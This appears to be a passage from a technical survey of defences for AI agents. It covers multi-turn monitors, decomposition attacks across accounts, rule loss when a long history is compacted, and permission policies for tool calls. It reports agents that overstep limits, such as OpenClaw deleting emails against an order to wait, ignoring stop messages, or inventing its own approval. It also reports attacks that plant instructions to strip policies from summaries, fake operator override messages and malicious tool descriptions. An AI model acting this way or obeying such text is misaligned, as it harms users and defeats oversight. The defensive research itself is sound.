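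Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early alarms may be acceptable when the user is pursuing a harmful goal. Counting alarms up to four messages before the window as on time raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the monitors also reacted to harmful requests that the agent declined. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of the runs on most models.

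One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and other models labelled when the harm in split tasks began. The attacks did not adapt to the monitors, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch a determined attacker.

### Running scores and summaries

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes more computation as the conversation grows. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a filter that reads only the latest turn processes 50,000 tokens over 100 turns, while one that rereads everything processes about 2.5 million. Reusing earlier computation can avoid much of this work. Another option is to keep a compact record of the conversation and update it after each turn.

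Mishra and colleagues track three signals. $S_1$ measures how far a summary of the current conversation has moved from the user's original purpose. $S_2$ measures how much sensitive information has accumulated, and $S_3$ how quickly the model's refusals are declining. After rescaling, they combine them into one score,

$$\text{risk}(t) = \alpha S_1(t) + \beta S_2(t) + \gamma S_3(t), \quad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1.$$

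This formula makes it easy to see why a conversation was flagged, but it performed poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60 on the researchers' paraphrased benchmark. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.) A small neural network trained on the signals reached 0.919 on attacks written by people, and Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier that read the full transcripts, reached 0.997.

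The accumulation signal partly counts names of people and places, so harmless conversations about Marie Curie or Alan Turing could score higher than conversations that assembled a profile of a fictional target. *Cognitive Firewall* describes one design in which the score fades over time. A user could get around such a score by asking for the last revenue figure long after the first two had stopped counting.

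Test data can make conversation-level filters look better than they are. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an existing dataset, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would score perfectly. They therefore made the harmful and harmless conversations in their own benchmark the same length.

### When long chats weaken safe behaviour

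A conversation can become dangerous without anyone trying to attack the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many more messages.

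OpenAI then planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, according to *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected for a high likelihood of failure. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compliance with OpenAI's own definition of desired behaviour rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

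*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how the failures develop, using simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania. The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between these users and nine chatbots, and another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Scores rose as conversations progressed, most steeply for users with mania and psychosis. The researchers attribute much of the risk to ordinarily supportive behaviour, such as validating a user's feelings, which, when repeated, can reinforce a delusion or dependence on the chatbot.

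To test whether one reply could change the course of a conversation, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, replaced it with a safer version, and continued both the original and corrected conversations. Later replies in the corrected version scored about 0.4 points lower, and the difference showed no significant decline over five turns. The effect is small, but it supports checking replies before the user sees them, because a bad reply becomes part of the context for the next one.

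The rise in scores doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe behaviour and their pressure on the chatbot may also have increased. The design of *Lost in Delusion* (2026) could help separate the two effects, since it keeps the final harmful phase at four turns and varies how long the user spends in milder distress. Weakening is also not inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 in the main study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, barely above the minimum. All nine chatbots are now old, and the researchers tested them without the extra safeguards of consumer products.

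Even one more message can undo a safe answer. In an example from *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots on WhatsApp, the chatbot correctly tells a user to seek emergency care, then withdraws that advice after the user plays down the symptom without adding any medical information. A filter that reads only the second reply might find nothing wrong.

One approach is to have the model itself weigh earlier turns. *TRACE* (2026) includes a system prompt that tells a model to review the whole conversation for a harmful direction but not to refuse merely because a topic is sensitive. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to do something similar. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting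 rates, so the percentages don't show how many unsafe responses remain.

The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one chat to another. With them, safe responses across several chats improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases involving harm to others. The model must still judge how much an old crisis matters. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this with simulated users who insist, without evidence, that they have recovered.

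### Harm split across sessions and accounts

A user who wants to hide a harmful task can open a new chat for each part. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites fraudulent job applicants who used language models at each step of recruitment, including cover letters and interview questions. Each request looked like something an honest applicant might ask.

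To catch such users, a provider can link requests from the same account. Checking only the most recent requests is simple, but it misses suspicious ones once enough harmless ones follow them. Brown and colleagues instead scored every request and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious from a history of as many as 400. A classifier then judged these requests together, and the provider could block further requests from a flagged account. With a 70-billion-parameter classifier, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for accounts. With an 8-billion-parameter classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

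This method still uses single-message scores to decide which requests to keep. A question about marketing costs would score low and might never enter the collection. Mixing in many harmless requests also raised false alarms for every classifier the researchers tested.

Account limits fail more completely when an attacker uses several accounts that the provider can't connect. Suppose three accounts each ask for one of the revenue figures. They may belong to three curious employees or to one person who will combine the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no analysis of the requests can distinguish these cases if the provider sees exactly the same thing in both. A stronger classifier would not help, because the provider still wouldn't know who receives the answers.

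The provider therefore faces a poor trade-off between security and usefulness. If attack requests look the same as ordinary requests for the same information, the provider has to block both at the same rate. Sun and colleagues allow at most 1% of these ordinary requests to be blocked. Their 91 test tasks need about four pieces of information each. If each request has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, an attacker would obtain all four pieces on the first attempt about 96% of the time ($0.99^4$), and could retry after a block. In their experiments, all ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

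Their theory does allow an effective defence in one case, when ordinary users make these requests from established accounts and attackers use new ones, because the provider can then treat new accounts with more suspicion. But that advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what gets blocked. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

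### False alarms and privacy

Pramod and colleagues used a 10% limit. At that limit, if one run in a thousand were harmful, their monitor of the agent's latest action would raise more than 100 false alarms for every harmful run it caught. That might be tolerable if an alarm only triggered a second automated check, as in Anthropic's cascade, but not if it ended the session or sent the conversation to a person.

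Human review also exposes private conversations. Pramod and colleagues call monitors a surveillance mechanism and warn that alarms on requests the agent was about to decline would still send users to human review. OpenAI's August 2025 post describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. The team can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. At that time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

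Errors matter more in longer records. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own tests, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note about suicidal intent could affect how ChatGPT treats a person in later chats. OpenAI restricts the summaries to serious safety concerns and keeps them for a limited time. A short retention period protects users, but it also lets an attacker wait until the record of earlier requests is deleted.

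## Keeping rules in force when the conversation history is shortened

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued while she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting it to kill the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

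Yue blamed compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the history, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. Her diagnosis may be incomplete. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told a questioner on X, whom Windows Central quoted, that she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages that arrived afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded stop command, the plain word "stop", but her messages were longer than that.

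### How compaction works

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness has to shorten the history of a long task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes how OpenClaw does it:

1. The harness compares the length of the history with a token budget.
2. If the history is too long, the harness sets aside the most recent turns, which stay word for word.
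3. It sends everything older to a model and asks for a summary.
4. The summary replaces the older turns, and the agent continues from the summary and the recent turns.
5. When the history fills up again, the model folds the newer turns into the existing summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of 100,000 tokens into summaries of a few hundred, an average ratio of 182 to 1. A summary that short has to leave out nearly everything, and it can easily omit an order to wait for approval because the agent can continue the task without it. If the user gave the order only once, later messages won't restore it.

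### The Governance Decay experiment

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In each of the nine tasks in its benchmark, ConstraintRot, the agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless turns, and then gets a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as sending to a recipient outside the company.

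Let $v(M, H)$ be the probability that model $M$ breaks the rule given history $H$, let $C(H)$ be the compacted history, and let $r$ be the forbidden request. The decay is

$$\Delta = v(M, [C(H); r]) - v(M, [H; r]).$$

Both terms use the same model and the same request, so the difference measures the effect of compaction alone.

Chen ran seven models on the nine tasks, three times each, under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. With no rule, it was 47%, so compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rule's effect. The rate after compaction varied widely by model. GLM-5.1 stayed at 0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached only 4%, while DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5 both reached 59%.

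A separate model judged whether the compacted text still contained the rule. On the five models Chen started with, agents broke the rule in 0% of the 90 episodes where the rule remained and 38% of the 315 where it did not. These figures include runs with an attacker as well as plain compaction.

The kind of rule mattered a great deal:

| Forbidden action | Kind of rule | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
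|---|---|---|
| Emailing in a language other than English | Company policy | 67 |
| Emailing outside the company | Company policy | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | Company policy | 43 |
| Spending over $100 | Company policy | 43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | Company policy | 33 |
| Deleting production data | Safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a private login key | Safety norm | 10 |
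| Disclosing a social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Switching off audit logs | Safety norm | 0 |

The average is about 50 points for company policies and 6 for safety norms. Models often refuse to disclose a social security number even without an instruction to refuse, because they learned to do so in training. They don't learn a particular company's spending limit that way, so an agent knows the limit only while the text is in its context. A safety test that used only widely shared norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

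How much a rule decays also depends on where it is stored. In Chen's test with three models and the five company policies, decay was zero when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It was 50 points for a standing instruction from the user, 45 for a memory entry and 33 for a tool result. Tom's Hardware notes that a rule in OpenClaw's memory file effectively survives compaction. This and Chen's result for memory entries can both be true, because a harness can either reload a memory file after each compaction or read it into the conversation once and then summarise it with everything else.

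Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries and ended every episode with a request to do the forbidden thing, so the 30% does not estimate how often this happens in practice. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

### Whether the summariser or the agent is at fault

An agent could break rules after its history is compacted into a summary, either because the summary omits them or because long histories make the agent less reliable at following them. To distinguish these causes, Chen tested GLM-5.1 with and without compaction. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. When a summary omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

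Chen then had three models write summaries for one another. Each cell below gives the violation rate over 15 runs on the company policies.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke the rule in the main experiment, but it did so in about half the runs when it worked from another model's summary, so its good record came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. This goes a little too far, because the violation rate varied with both. It ranged from 9% to 60% across summarisers, averaged over agents, and from 29% to 55% across agents, averaged over summarisers. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for the summaries should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if the agent's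 model stays the same.

The summariser also reads whatever the agent has read, including text from strangers, so an attacker can plant an instruction in a document to leave the policy out of the summary. Chen's standard version of this attack produced violations in 28% of episodes, no more than compaction alone, though it raised GLM-5.1's violation rate from 0% to 22%. When Chen tried several wordings and kept the best one for each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the company policies rose from 0% to 65%. Because the attack removes the policy from the agent's context, it leaves no forbidden instruction there for a filter to find.

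### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues re-enacted Yue's case with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent had the same order to wait. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the order in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). This makes Yue's diagnosis plausible, although it can't confirm what happened on her computer. The 100 sessions also came from only 20 different summaries.

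The ConPACT benchmark covers "side constraints", which are user instructions that govern how the agent works without being the goal itself. Its 15 constraints, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", each appear at the start of long histories of chat, tool use and web research. On average, the compacted text kept 17% of the constraints.

That average combines very different results. Two of the methods, which shorten the text without summarising it, kept almost nothing. The open-weight models averaged about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, averaged 50%, but its results varied widely with the task and the summarisation prompt. Its lowest result (6.7%, on chat) and its highest (98%, on research) both came from a prompt that reserves a section for the user's constraints. The researchers had built each chat history by joining many separate conversations (128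 on average in the 100,000-token set), so a summariser could reasonably have treated an instruction from the first one as out of date.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) tested larger commercial models on hours-long coding and research tasks. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the harness compacted the conversation history earlier and more often, because the goal was fixed and the agents could reread their own files. However, the summaries lost rules in one benchmark, where the agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch and the user's first message states three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist.

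The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions with agents, in which users had set 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) applied the summarisation prompt from Anthropic's coding agent to the rules of 20 working agents.

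| Study | Rules | Model writing the summary | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 test instructions | Open-weight models | About 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 test instructions | GPT-5.4-mini | About 50% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules of 20 agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% after one compaction, 10% after five |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating | Three commercial models | About 69% after one compaction, 36% after ten |
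| Salle and colleagues | Users' constraints in real sessions | Various, in Claude Code | 81% |

Leading commercial models also lose rules, though less often than the 17% figure suggests. The choice of model explains much of the spread. In the program-rebuilding task, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GPT models, which compacted more often and so had more late summaries, but they were already losing more than one rule at the first compaction. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

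Summaries also keep fewer rules when the history is longer. In ConPACT's tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but the best open-weight result at 100,000 tokens was 36%. The summaries were about the same length in both cases, so the longer histories left less room for each rule. The size of the model's context window probably matters less than it seems to. GPT-5.3-Codex has the smallest window of the models Salle and colleagues tested, but they compacted the histories at the same lengths for every model.

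The third factor is how closely the rule relates to the task. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, which is information a summariser needs to continue the work. ConPACT's instructions were unrelated to the histories around them. When Wang and colleagues tested constraints that occur naturally in coding tasks, most of them worded as prohibitions, no method kept more than 28.6%.

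### Whether a lost rule leads to a violation

Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules more often after a summary dropped them. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke 0.6% of dropped rules before the next compaction and 0.3% of kept ones. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but either difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of its 12 offending runs, so compaction can't explain most of its cheating.

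These results look much milder than Chen's 0% and 38%, but they aren't directly comparable. Chen always followed the compaction with a request to break the rule, whereas half of the constraints dropped in the real sessions never became relevant again. A lost rule is harmless until the agent has a reason to break it, so the danger is greatest when the task itself provides that reason. For example, an agent cleaning up an inbox has a reason to delete emails.

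### Summaries that invent permissions

A summary can also contain a restriction or a permission that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries written by two small open-weight models with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an invented permission.

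False authorisations are rarer but more dangerous. In one example, someone approved a renaming and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary still presented the approval as valid, subject to a condition, and the agent did the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced sentences containing false authorisations with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu had not planned the first comparison in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

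Invented restrictions mostly waste the user's time with needless requests for approval. Chu traced many of them to a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence explaining the source of such requirements cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks.

### Pinning rules outside the summary

The simplest protection is to keep the rules out of the summariser's input. In Chen's constraint pinning, the harness stores the rules in a separate buffer, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the resulting context contains them. With pinning, violations fell to 0% for all seven models, including under the standard attacks. The pinned text used about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was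 only in the full history.

Pinning can fail when someone falsely tells the model that a rule no longer applies. Chen added a fake operator message to the recent part of the conversation, saying that a new policy replaced the pinned ones, and violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules reduced violations to 10%, a difference of only 4 runs in 60. The model can use only the text to determine whether the operator sent a message, and the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that models rely largely on style to do this. Chen concludes that real policy changes need a channel outside the text.

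An agent can also fail to follow a pinned rule. When Wang and colleagues repeated the order to wait right after compaction, their agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then acted on it.

### Finding the rules to pin

Pinning requires the harness to identify which sentences are rules. A developer can mark company policies in advance, but users state their rules in the middle of a conversation. Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve every constraint helps only partly. On ConPACT's chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

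Wang and colleagues got better results from a separate small model that reads each user message as it arrives, copies any lasting instruction into a list, and never touches the summary. The harness adds the list after each compaction. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to at least 93%. Retention was lowest, at 88%, for limits on what the agent may do, which is the kind of rule Yue gave.

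The small model might have left her order, "Don't action until I tell you to," off the list because it concerned one inbox. The model's prompt tells it to keep an instruction only if it would still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and to ignore instructions about the current task. The list also only grows, so a rule that the user later withdraws could stay on it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues use a broader test, asking whether losing an item would make some action unsafe. This includes facts that function as rules, such as a patient's penicillin allergy. Their system keeps those items in full, compresses the rest, and checks that every rule is present before the agent continues. It kept 96% of the rules over five compactions. But the check covers only what the classifier recognised as a rule, so anything it misses can still be lost.

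### Hiding old tool results

Tool results usually make up most of a long history, and a harness can remove them without rewriting anything. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of results, replaces older ones with a short placeholder, and leaves the user's messages unchanged. Task scores on their research benchmark stayed close to those with summaries alone.

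Hiding results would have suited Yue's task, where emails filled the context and her order took up one line. The agent would lose the text of emails it had already read, so it would need to write down its suggestions as it went. But hiding results only postpones the problem, because the remaining text eventually fills the context too, and Salle and colleagues still used summaries at that point. Deleting the oldest messages is worse. In Chen's comparison, that method produced the most violations (38%), while one that always kept the first turn produced none.

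Mechanical methods are also easier to test. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compared three ways of compacting a coding agent's history. The two mechanical methods produced the same first result on every run, apart from details such as timestamps, while the written summary was different each time. A developer can therefore check once whether a mechanical method keeps the user's first message, but a written summary may omit a rule that summaries in earlier tests kept.

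### Moving the rule into code

Some rules don't need to be in the context because code can enforce them. In the re-enactment by Wang and colleagues, the delete tool ran whenever the model called it, so the user's order was the only protection. A permission rule could hold every deletion until the user approves it, and would work the same way whatever the summary contained. Code could enforce ConstraintRot's spending limit, approved region and ban on outside email addresses just as easily. The ban on emailing status reports is harder to enforce, because something has to decide whether an email is a status report.

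## Permission rules and sandboxes for tool calls

Before running a tool call, the harness can pass it through a policy check. The check receives the tool's name and arguments, the user's identity, and the session's state, such as how many emails the agent has already sent. It then allows the call, denies it, or refers it to a person for approval. In the simplest designs, the check is ordinary code that never reads the conversation, so an attacker's email that manipulates the model has no influence on the check's decision.

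### A policy for the email assistant

Suppose the user wants the summary of Project X emails to go to a manager named Sam Lee. A developer could write this policy for the task, with the harness applying the first row that matches:

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search mailbox | Any search terms | Allow |
| Send email | Any recipient is outside the company | Deny |
| Send email | Sam Lee is the only recipient, and the agent has sent nothing yet | Allow |
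| Send email | Any other case | Ask the user |
| Any other tool | Any arguments | Deny |

Three calls show how it works:

- The agent sends the summary to Sam Lee. Sam works at the company and the agent has sent nothing yet, so the email goes out.
- The agent confuses Sam Lee with Sam Reed, another manager. The harness asks the user, who can correct the address.
- A planted instruction gets the agent to forward private mail to a stranger. The harness denies the call and returns an error message, and the agent can carry on with the summary.

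Denying every tool that the policy doesn't mention is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a developer who adds a tool may forget to update the list. But the policy only checks who receives the email, so an attacker could still get the agent to send Sam a false summary.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The policy follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the authority its current task requires. This limits the damage from a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority it holds for someone else. A stranger can trick the assistant just as easily under this policy, but gains little because the assistant can write only to Sam.

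Outside text still has to influence what the agent does. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the file's identifier from a search result, which might also contain a request to send a copy to an attacker. The identifier fills in a detail of an action the user authorised, while the attacker's request adds a new action. The paper's system, SARA, lets a tool result suggest an action, but before the action runs, it looks for independent support in the user's request and earlier authorised calls. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in its four main tests. But SARA uses a language model for some of these judgements, so it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

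### Hiding forbidden tools from the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents discover and call tools on outside servers. A server sends a list with each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and the harness puts this list in the model's context.

Uppala (2026) points out in *Prompts Don't Protect* that MCP has no built-in way to limit an agent to the tools that suit its role. Developers often just tell the model which tools it may use. Uppala instead put a proxy between the agent and the servers. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only the tools for that role. It checks the role again when a call arrives, in case the model calls a tool that wasn't on the list.

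Uppala tested three models on 200 tasks designed to get them to use a forbidden tool. In one task, an analytics agent receives a message from someone who claims to be the chief financial officer and demands an urgent $5,000 refund. A separate test measured how many of 140 ordinary requests the models completed.

| Model | Forbidden calls, no rules | Forbidden calls, rules in prompt | Forbidden calls, proxy | Ordinary requests completed, rules in prompt | Ordinary requests completed, proxy |
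|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

The proxy's rates of successful forbidden calls are zero by design, because it refuses to run those calls. The other rates are probably too high, since Uppala forced the models to pick a tool on every task. Rules in the prompt may be nearly enough for one model but have little effect on another. When the models were free to decline requests that their permitted tools couldn't fulfil, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call 99% of the time with rules only in the prompt. Qwen made none 35% of the time with rules only in the prompt, compared with 86% behind the proxy.

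The proxy never denied a permitted call in the test of ordinary requests. Completion rates differed because the models' outputs changed when they were given a shorter list, and Qwen completed fewer requests with the shorter list.

Hiding tools is also a coarse control. The email assistant needs the sending tool, so the proxy has to show it, and the proxy's role check doesn't cover the recipient's address.

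### Malicious tool descriptions

A tool's description enters the context before the agent calls any tool, so whoever controls an MCP server can plant instructions in the description. Uppala's proxy doesn't protect against this, because the malicious description may belong to a tool the agent is allowed to use.

Reviewing tools before installation helps only partly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a mail tool whose code sends whatever text the model provides. In the benign version, the tool's description contains instructions to fill in a fixed template, while in the malicious version it contains instructions to copy a password from the context. The code is identical in both versions, so inspecting it can't distinguish them. A reviewer might notice the malicious instructions by reading the description, but the attacker can word them to look harmless.

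PACE therefore checks each call just before it runs, when the actual arguments are available, against permissions that it derives only from the user's request. In a small test with attacks that adapted to PACE, none of 30 attempts to exceed those permissions succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

### Where the rules come from

Three other systems check a call's arguments in code but get their rules from different places. In Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task. NOMOS translates a company's written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. ToolFence derives permissions from the user's request and ties each sensitive argument to an approved source.

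*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its system with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack, so the agent needs more tools, and the policy-writing model proposes a wider policy. Later, the agent reads a planted email with an instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the model might propose allowing that too.

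Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Before replacing $P$ with a new policy $P'$, a solver (a program that decides whether a logical statement holds) tests whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, the harness applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Only 6% of updates in AgentDojo needed approval.

This guarantees that permissions never grow unnoticed, but it did not contribute to Progent's main result. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user in their main tests by automatically approving every expansion. The fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore shows how well the model wrote narrow policies. Attack success was 2.5% when the initial policy was kept throughout, and 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

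In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that rules extracted by a language model are often unsafe to enforce as written. A retail policy said to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could proceed. Such structural defects affected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for the retailer. NOMOS compares each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.

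Some bad rules pass this comparison. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old transcripts through the rules. The bad rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

The finished rules also help when there is no attacker. In simulated airline customer service, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in retail from 30.8% to 6.9%. These figures cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded as rules, and nothing enforces the rest. The compiler found candidate rules in six of the airline policy's eight sections.

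*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses attacks that use a permitted tool with a different argument from the one the user intended. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. A rule that merely allows payments would also let the agent pay an account number from a malicious message. ToolFence requires the amount to match the user's request and the account number to come from the bill. It also allows the payment only once, so an attacker can't make the agent repeat it.

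If the agent turns out to need a step that the original permissions omit, a separate language model can review the step and grant a new permission. In a test on Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, removing this reviewer cut utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. Removing the checks on argument sources raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

The table below shows the main AgentDojo results. Each cell gives the rate without the control, then with it. Progent's utility figures are those Yu and colleagues cite from an earlier version of the paper.

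| Design | Test | Attack success | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Banking tasks, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS | Banking tasks, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |

Only the two banking rows compare designs on the same tasks and model. Yu and colleagues developed one of the two systems, and with only 16 legitimate tasks, the difference in utility could be due to chance. The difference in attack success comes largely from requests to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, which were involved in 12 of the 16 successful attacks against Progent. A policy based on such a request couldn't specify the account either. NOMOS stopped the attacks with a rule, taken from the written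 policy, that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. The rule also blocked a legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in the bill.

### How permitted calls still cause harm

An injection can change what the agent does even where the table shows a zero. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs with NOMOS, the agent made a payment that the injection had asked for, but to someone the user had paid before. The rule allowed the payment, and the benchmark didn't count it as a successful attack because the money never reached the attacker. With a second model, the agent made such payments in 11 of 140 runs, totaling $41,250.

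In a separate test of ToolFence's permissions, the remaining errors all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the number's source can't help there, because the user supplied it. ToolFence also failed to stop many attacks spread over several records, which can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work. It cut the success rate of such attacks from 76.3% to 29.4% on Qwen3-max. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the reviewing model granting overly broad permissions.

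Tighter rules can also block the user's work. On the AgentDojo tasks that use Slack, NOMOS's repair of one rule stopped all 15 attacks (out of 105) that had previously succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on names or addresses that it finds while reading, and the stricter rule blocks those actions.

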